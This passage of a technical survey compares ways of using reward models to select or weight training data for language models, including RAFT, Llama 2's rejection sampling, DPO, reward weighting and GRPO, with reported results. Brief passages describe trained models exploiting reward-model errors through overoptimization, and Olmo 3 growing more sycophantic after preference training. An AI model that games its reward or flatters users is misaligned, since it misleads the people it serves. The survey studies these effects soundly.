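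A judge's explanation doesn't settle whether its choice was sound. With only two answers to choose from, a judge with bad reasons is still right half the time, and training that rewards correct verdicts reinforces the bad reasons along with the good ones. The *EnGRICH* team addressed this with 12,000 critiques written by people. They used the critiques to train a second model that reads a prompt and two answers and lists the points a sound judgement of them should cover. It can therefore also make lists for pairs that nobody has critiqued. When the judge's verdict was correct, they gave it an extra reward in proportion to

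2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points it covers correctly, u the number it omits and e the number it gets wrong. A judgement that covers three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67.

Without this reward, 26% of the judge's correct verdicts on a general dataset rested on unreliable explanations, compared with 17% when it was included. Accuracy on the Reddit stories also fell, from 69.6% to 67.2%. When the judge was then used to guide reinforcement learning of a small model, the model's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 15.2 to 21.4, compared with 19.2 when the judge had learned only from verdicts. GPT-5.5 assessed both the explanations and the benchmark answers, so language models did everything in this experiment except write the original critiques and preference labels.

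### Filtering writing data with a critic

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a learned scorer can pick good training data for writing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on 50,000 language-model judgements, and it agreed with their human annotators 83% of the time. They then used it to score 24,000 writing examples, each against five criteria written for that task, and discarded half. Finally they fine-tuned two small models on either the full set or the remaining 12,000:

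| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | All 24,000 examples | Filtered 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, *WritingBench* (out of 10) | 7.43 | 8.46 | 8.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *WritingBench* (out of 10) | 6.35 | 8.45 | 8.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, second benchmark | 4.39 | 4.69 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second benchmark | 3.12 | 4.65 | 4.65 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the table came from fine-tuning on the examples, whether or not they were filtered. Filtering added 0.03 to 0.04 points on the first benchmark and almost nothing on the second. Wu and colleagues present the results as proof that the critic identifies high-quality writing, but the table supports a weaker claim. The critic that chose the examples also produced the *WritingBench* scores, so even the small gain might reflect the critic's preferences. No human readers compared the trained models.

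Filtering halved the amount of training without lowering the scores. But a random half of the examples might have done just as well, and the researchers did not test this. Lambert recommends this control for rejection sampling. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the result is due to the critic's choices and how much to redundant data.

The setup also differs from RAFT in ways that could hide a benefit. The critic filtered an existing dataset instead of choosing among several answers the model had sampled for the same prompt. Scores for different tasks may not be comparable, so discarding the lower-scoring half of the whole dataset may have removed hard tasks along with bad writing. Wu and colleagues also report limiting the critic's input to 2,048 tokens, although they let the models write up to 16,000.

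A better experiment would not be very expensive. A developer could sample eight stories per prompt, fine-tune one copy of the model on the story the critic scored highest in each set and another copy on a random story from each set, and ask readers to compare the two models' stories for 500 new prompts. With one vote per prompt, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, so the experiment would probably detect a preference of 55% or more. If several readers judged each pair, and some judged it twice, the results would also show whether the critic had selected better stories or only the style that most readers prefer.

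## Practice in model training and the main alternatives

Developers usually fine-tune a model on selected answers as one of several training stages, and few publish enough detail to show how much the selection helped. The best-documented early case is still Llama 2, which Meta described in a 2023 paper.

### Llama 2's recipe

Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model, and up to the fourth it used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each version, it sampled K answers to each prompt from the latest model, scored them with the best reward model available, and fine-tuned on the top-scoring answer. RAFT keeps training the same model from round to round, but Meta started each version from the base model, so the previous version could influence the new one only through the selected answers.

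The developers sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the answers the reward model scored highest. They therefore did not have to sample separately for each model size, but they left the effect on the smaller models for later study. In RAFT, a small GPT-Neo model had learned more from a larger model's answers than from its own.

Before training, the developers compared the highest reward among N samples with the median, for N up to 100. The gap widens as N grows, and *Llama 2* treats it as the potential gain from selection. This measure is optimistic because it relies on the reward model's own scores, and RAFT's training closed only 57% of a similar gap.

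The best sampling temperature also changed between rounds. For a version that had already been through this training, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, probably because training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers and getting the same variety then takes a higher temperature. At a temperature of 1.25, for example, odds of 10 to 1 between two tokens fall to about 6 to 1. The small model in the RAFT experiments could produce random symbols above a temperature of 1, so developers have to find the right setting by testing the current model.

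After the fourth version, Meta added PPO. The developers fine-tuned on selected answers, then ran PPO on the resulting model before sampling again. They say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling generates K answers to each prompt, all from the model as it was at the start of the round, while PPO generates one answer per prompt, with each batch coming from a model that earlier batches have already changed. Meta's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 steps of 512 answers each, which took 18 to 37 hours for the largest model at 330 seconds per step.

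For PPO, Meta combined two reward models. Training used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below that cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. A developer could use a similar rule to reject answers before ranking the rest, though with the same cutoff nearly half of the unsafe ones would get through.

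The final model's results against ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored the model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. Its lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the last version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, who saw a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so the two models were close to even. None of these figures isolates the effect of selection, because the prompts, preference data and reward models also changed from version to version.

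### What recent model reports say

*GLM-4.5* (2025), which describes a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, contains the clearest recent statement about filtering with learned reward models. Z.ai sampled answers from several expert models and filtered them in stages. It removed answers that were repetitive, truncated or badly formatted, checked correctness where a question had an objective answer, and used reward models to filter answers to subjective questions. The description of these filters gives no cutoff for the reward models and no comparison with unfiltered answers, so it shows that developers still use the method but not how well it works.

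*Libra* (2025), a paper on a reward model for reasoning tasks, uses no learned scores to select its training data. It samples answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and keeps only the correct ones for verifiable problems. For general tasks it keeps every answer, so that no reward model influences the training. Keeping every answer is reasonable when they come from a much stronger model, because even an average one is probably better than what the student would write.

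*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a model for physical-world agents, combined rejection sampling with reinforcement learning. Its developers used a verifier throughout, with a separate passing threshold for each kind of task. They trained a fresh copy from the pretrained checkpoint, following a recipe they credit to DeepSeek. Like Meta, they did not continue from the model that had written the answers.

A developer can also use a learned score to reject every candidate if there is a baseline to compare it with. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's next item from their history. A teacher model writes K lines of reasoning for each training case, and a frozen model measures how much each one improves the prediction of the correct item. The developers keep the best one only if it leads to a better prediction than the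 history alone. This keeps the best of K poor candidates out of the training data, but it requires a known correct answer, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing a condolence letter.

Other developers use preference-trained reward models for reinforcement learning instead. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one trained on human preferences. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback follows supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiers.

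### Training on random answers as a control

Lambert's book comes with code that runs the random-selection control on GSM8K. The code samples and scores the answers once, then trains on four different selections from them:

| Selected by score | Random control |
|---|---|
| Best answer to each prompt | Random answer to each prompt |
| Top-scoring answers overall | Same number of random answers overall |

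A control trained on randomly chosen answers is necessary because fine-tuning on a model's own answers can change its performance even without selection. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems before training, 66% after training on the best-scoring answers, and 65% after training on random ones. Without the control, a developer would attribute the whole six-point gain to the reward model, although selecting answers with it added only one point.

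The top row of the table is the cleaner test, because choosing the top scores overall also changes which prompts the model trains on. A difference in the bottom row could therefore come from better answers or from a different mix of prompts.

Lambert also suggests repeating the comparison with more answers per prompt and with a weaker model. Using a weaker model helps to show whether selection makes up for poor answers or only chooses among good ones.

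Because GSM8K has an answer key, the final accuracy can be measured without the reward model. For stories or letters, readers would have to compare the two trained models' answers. A third copy, trained on the longest answer to each prompt, would then be a useful comparison. If readers liked that copy as much as the one trained on the best-scoring answers, the reward model might be doing little more than measuring length.

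### Other ways to use the same scores

RAFT ignores every answer except the winner, and it ignores the margin of victory. Other methods use more of the information. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Method | What training does |
|---|---|
| RAFT | Imitates the answer that scored 3 |
| Reward-weighted training, β = 1 | Imitates all four, with 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% of the weight |
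| DPO on the top and bottom answers | Makes the 3 more likely relative to the 0 |
| GRPO | Makes the 2 and the 3 more likely, and the 0 and the 1 less likely |

PPO can learn from a single answer per prompt. It makes an answer more likely if the answer's score is higher than the critic predicted, and less likely if the score is lower.

Imitation trains the model toward a specific answer. Learning from bad answers gets more out of each sample but gives less control, because lowering the probability of one answer doesn't determine which others become more likely.

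### Preference pairs and statistical rejection sampling

DPO compares how far training has moved the model toward each answer in a pair. With p and q as the current and starting models' probabilities, A as the preferred answer and B as the other, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = γ × [ln(p(A)/q(A)) − ln(p(B)/q(B))].

This is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, with m in place of the difference in scores. At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With γ = 0.05, the two log ratios must differ by 20 nats for m to reach 1 and the loss to fall to 0.31. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, scores for different prompts don't need to be comparable.

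The developer still has to decide which answers to pair. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, by researchers at Google, criticizes best-of-K for trusting the reward model too much. The researchers instead drew 64 answers to each prompt and chose eight of them by strict rejection sampling. The acceptance probability is still exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), but r_max is now the highest score among the answers not yet accepted.

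The researchers describe β as a measure of how much the developer trusts the reward model. At β = 0.5, an answer one point below the highest remaining score has a 14% chance of acceptance. At β = 5 the chance is 82%, so the scores have little effect, and as β approaches zero the procedure comes closer to taking the eight highest-scoring answers. The researchers tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on a summarization task, and 0.5 worked best. Always taking the top eight did worse even when judged by the reward model, possibly because those answers were too alike to make informative pairs.

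They then paired up the eight answers, had the reward model pick the better one in each pair, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on the results. For comparison, they also ran RAFT and ReST, a method that fine-tunes on every answer whose score passes a threshold. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the reference answers:

| Training method | Summaries, by reward model | Summaries, by separate language model | Dialogue, by reward model | Dialogue, by separate language model |
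|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | 49.0% | 34.4% | 43.5% | 15.6% |
| RAFT | 74.8% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 25.0% |
| DPO on the original human-labelled pairs | 84.4% | 67.7% | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO loss, pairs of ordinary samples | 88.6% | 69.0% | 85.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO loss, pairs from statistical rejection sampling | 92.4% | 71.9% | 86.9% | 41.0% |

RAFT did much better than the threshold method, which supports choosing answers within each prompt. But the same reward model was considerably more useful for labelling pairs than for picking a single answer to imitate. On dialogue, training on pairs of ordinary samples instead of using RAFT raised the win rate from 25.0% to 39.6% with the separate judge, while the statistical sampling step added only 1.4 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RAFT, which had only one round here and normally runs for ten or more.

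Human raters compared the three models trained on pairs but did not evaluate RAFT. For summaries, they chose the model trained with statistical rejection sampling 48% of the time, the one trained on human-labelled pairs 21%, and the one trained on pairs of ordinary samples 10%. For dialogue, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%, respectively. The sampling step therefore seems to have made a bigger difference in the human ratings than in the automatic ones. On summaries, the raters also ranked the other two models in the opposite order from the automatic judge.

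The same experiments also showed what looks like mild overoptimization. When the researchers ran the eight answers through a knockout tournament, which produces more pairs among high-scoring answers, the win rate measured by the reward model rose from 92.4% to 93.4%, but the win rate measured by the separate judge fell from 71.9% to 71.7%.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) also combined rejection sampling with DPO in *RS-DPO* and reported better results than with either method alone or with PPO.

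Preference pairs don't always need a scorer. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, started from answers that no longer helped when the model was trained to imitate them. Pairing them with even worse answers made them useful again, because this approach depends mostly on the difference in quality within a pair. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the pairs combined an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and GPT judged another 125,000.

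After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before. Training only on the pairs chosen by model size produced more of this behavior than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. Training without a learned score therefore doesn't prevent a model from picking up a bias that the preferred answers happen to share.

### Weighting answers by reward

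Reward-weighted training keeps every sample and multiplies its training loss by

e^(r/β),

where r is the score. Since the samples come from the starting model, the weighted data represent a distribution proportional to q(y) × e^(r/β), which is the ideal solution to PPO's problem with KL coefficient β. The developer gets that target with ordinary fine-tuning and without discarding any samples.

The size of the scores now matters, and so does whether they are on the same scale across prompts. If a reward model adds an arbitrary 2 points to every cover letter's score, then at β = 1 each cover letter counts 7.4 times as much in training as it otherwise would. Subtracting each prompt's average score first would remove this effect.

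Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, compared weighting with selection on BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before making an image. They checked by hand about 50 example prompts in each of five categories that such models often get wrong, such as showing a set number of objects ("5 birds sitting on a power line"). A Llama language model then wrote about 3,500 similar prompts, and BAGEL generated about 100 samples for each. They scored each image by the probability that a vision-language model assigned to "yes" when asked whether the image matched its prompt.

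For rejection sampling, they kept every sample that scored at least 0.5, which was 57.1% of the 357,300 samples, and gave all of these equal weight. For reward weighting, they used all the samples with β = 0.2. They also fine-tuned a copy on all the samples with equal weight, which serves much the same purpose as Lambert's random control:

| Model | Simple object prompts | Long, detailed prompts | World knowledge | Text within images | Diversity |
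|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.78 | 84.01 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.209 |
| All samples, equal weight | 0.79 | 83.57 | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Samples scoring 0.5 or more | 0.78 | 83.82 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.134 |
| All samples, weighted by reward | 0.83 | 84.37 | 0.72 | 0.189 | 0.141 |

Rejection sampling did not beat the starting model on any of the first four measures, while reward weighting improved all four. Rejection sampling slightly raised two other scores, for matching the prompt and for reasoning, but so did training on all the samples, so little of the improvement came from the filter. Most of the loss of diversity also occurred without any selection.

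Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains came from how training applied the reward, not from filtering alone. However, their filter was weak. Keeping 57% of the samples raises any one sample's share of the training data by a factor of at most 1.75, a shift of 0.56 nats. Keeping the best of 8 samples for each prompt gives a shift of 1.20 nats, and keeping the best of 100 would give 3.6. The weights were also more selective than the threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1, a sample that scores 1 counts 12 times as much as one that scores 0.5, whereas the threshold treats the two alike. The study is therefore good evidence against a loose threshold, but it doesn't show whether weighting would beat best-of-K.

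The choice of scorer also mattered. When Chen and colleagues weighted the samples with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, the score for simple object prompts rose only to 0.80. The scores for detailed prompts and world knowledge fell below those of the starting model, to 83.18 and 0.68. The scorer that worked was close to a correctness check, so these results are weaker evidence about images where the goal is beauty or mood.

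The choice of prompts also affected the results. A set written in the style of the object benchmark gave nearly the same result on that benchmark, 0.82, but lowered the score for text within images to 0.006. In that set, all the samples passed the 0.5 mark for 20.4% of the prompts, compared with 4.7% in the researchers' own set. When all the samples for a prompt are about equally good, weighting them or selecting among them has little effect.

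### RAFT against GRPO in mathematics

The strongest recent results for RAFT come from tasks with a verifier. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics problems, with four answers per problem and an automatic checker. For RAFT, they kept the correct answers. GRPO used both correct and incorrect ones, and gave each answer an "advantage" of

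(score − average score for the prompt) / standard deviation of scores for the prompt.

They also tested RAFT++, which adjusts for the fact that the model changes while it trains on a batch of stored answers. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, and stops reinforcing a token once that ratio has risen too far. These are the average accuracies on three benchmarks:

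| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO, and RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO. Repeated rounds of DPO, which trains on preference pairs, did worse than RAFT, reaching only 48.8% on the Qwen model. Training on pairs had done better on summaries and dialogue with a learned reward model.

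RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down and fell behind. Its answers had lost variety much sooner than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues think that training on wrong answers too, as GRPO does, keeps the model exploring. When they relaxed the limit on how far a token's probability could rise, RAFT++ kept more variety and performed better late in training.

They also looked into why GRPO beats a simpler reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones. Most of the gain came from skipping problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. GRPO does this automatically, because identical scores give every answer an advantage of zero. Dividing by the scores' standard deviation contributed very little.

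This explanation depends on having a verifier. A learned scorer almost never gives four answers identical scores, so GRPO no longer skips the prompts on which every answer is bad. If the scores are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the model trains just as hard on differences that may be noise. RAFT has a similar problem because it always keeps the highest-scoring answer. The mathematics results don't show which method is affected more.

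There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to subjective tasks. A reward model's mistakes do more harm as training continues and the model being trained learns to exploit them, a problem that a sound answer key avoids. RAFT's fast start could therefore help if the developer stops early, but it could also hurt, since RAFT++ also moved away from the starting model faster in the early stages. A loss of variety that lowers mathematics scores by a few points may be a much bigger drawback in a model that writes stories.

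### What a perfectly accurate scorer guarantees

RAFT and reinforcement learning also need different things from a scorer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a scorer that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always the best possible one for best-of-K, but can be a poor one for policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which includes PPO and GRPO.

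The K answers are the same whichever scorer ranks them. A perfectly accurate scorer puts them in the true order and always picks the best, so no other scorer can do better on average. The gaps between the scores make no difference because only the order determines which answer is picked. Xu and colleagues use the same argument to show that selecting with a particular reward model gives the highest possible result on that reward model.

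For policy-gradient methods, the gaps are essential. These methods change the model according to how much the scores differ among the answers it is likely to write. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a scorer gives them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. Best-of-K works perfectly with these scores, but a policy-gradient method that uses them directly gets almost no signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

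(variance of the scores)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate scorer and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, as long as the inaccurate scorer gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model to stand in for true quality. They trained five ordinary reward models on the strong model's preferences and built a sixth scorer that kept its exact ranking but squeezed most of the scores together. They put all the scores on a common scale so that differences in variance would not just reflect different units. The sixth scorer was perfectly accurate, but it raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. For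 the first couple of passes through the data, one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

This advantage for selection is real but narrow. The proof covers the answers that best-of-K picks, not the model that a developer then trains on them. In the RAFT experiments, much better training examples sometimes produced only a slightly better model. The proof also holds only when ranking accuracy is perfect, because a few large errors can outweigh many correct rankings.

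The pairs a developer uses to measure accuracy also matter. One of the five reward models, trained only on a public dataset, ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs written by the language model in training. Another, trained only on that language model's own answers, ranked 63% of the public pairs and 66% of the language model's pairs correctly. The second reward model is more accurate on the language model's own answers, which are all that best-of-K compares, even though the first looks clearly better on the usual kind of benchmark.
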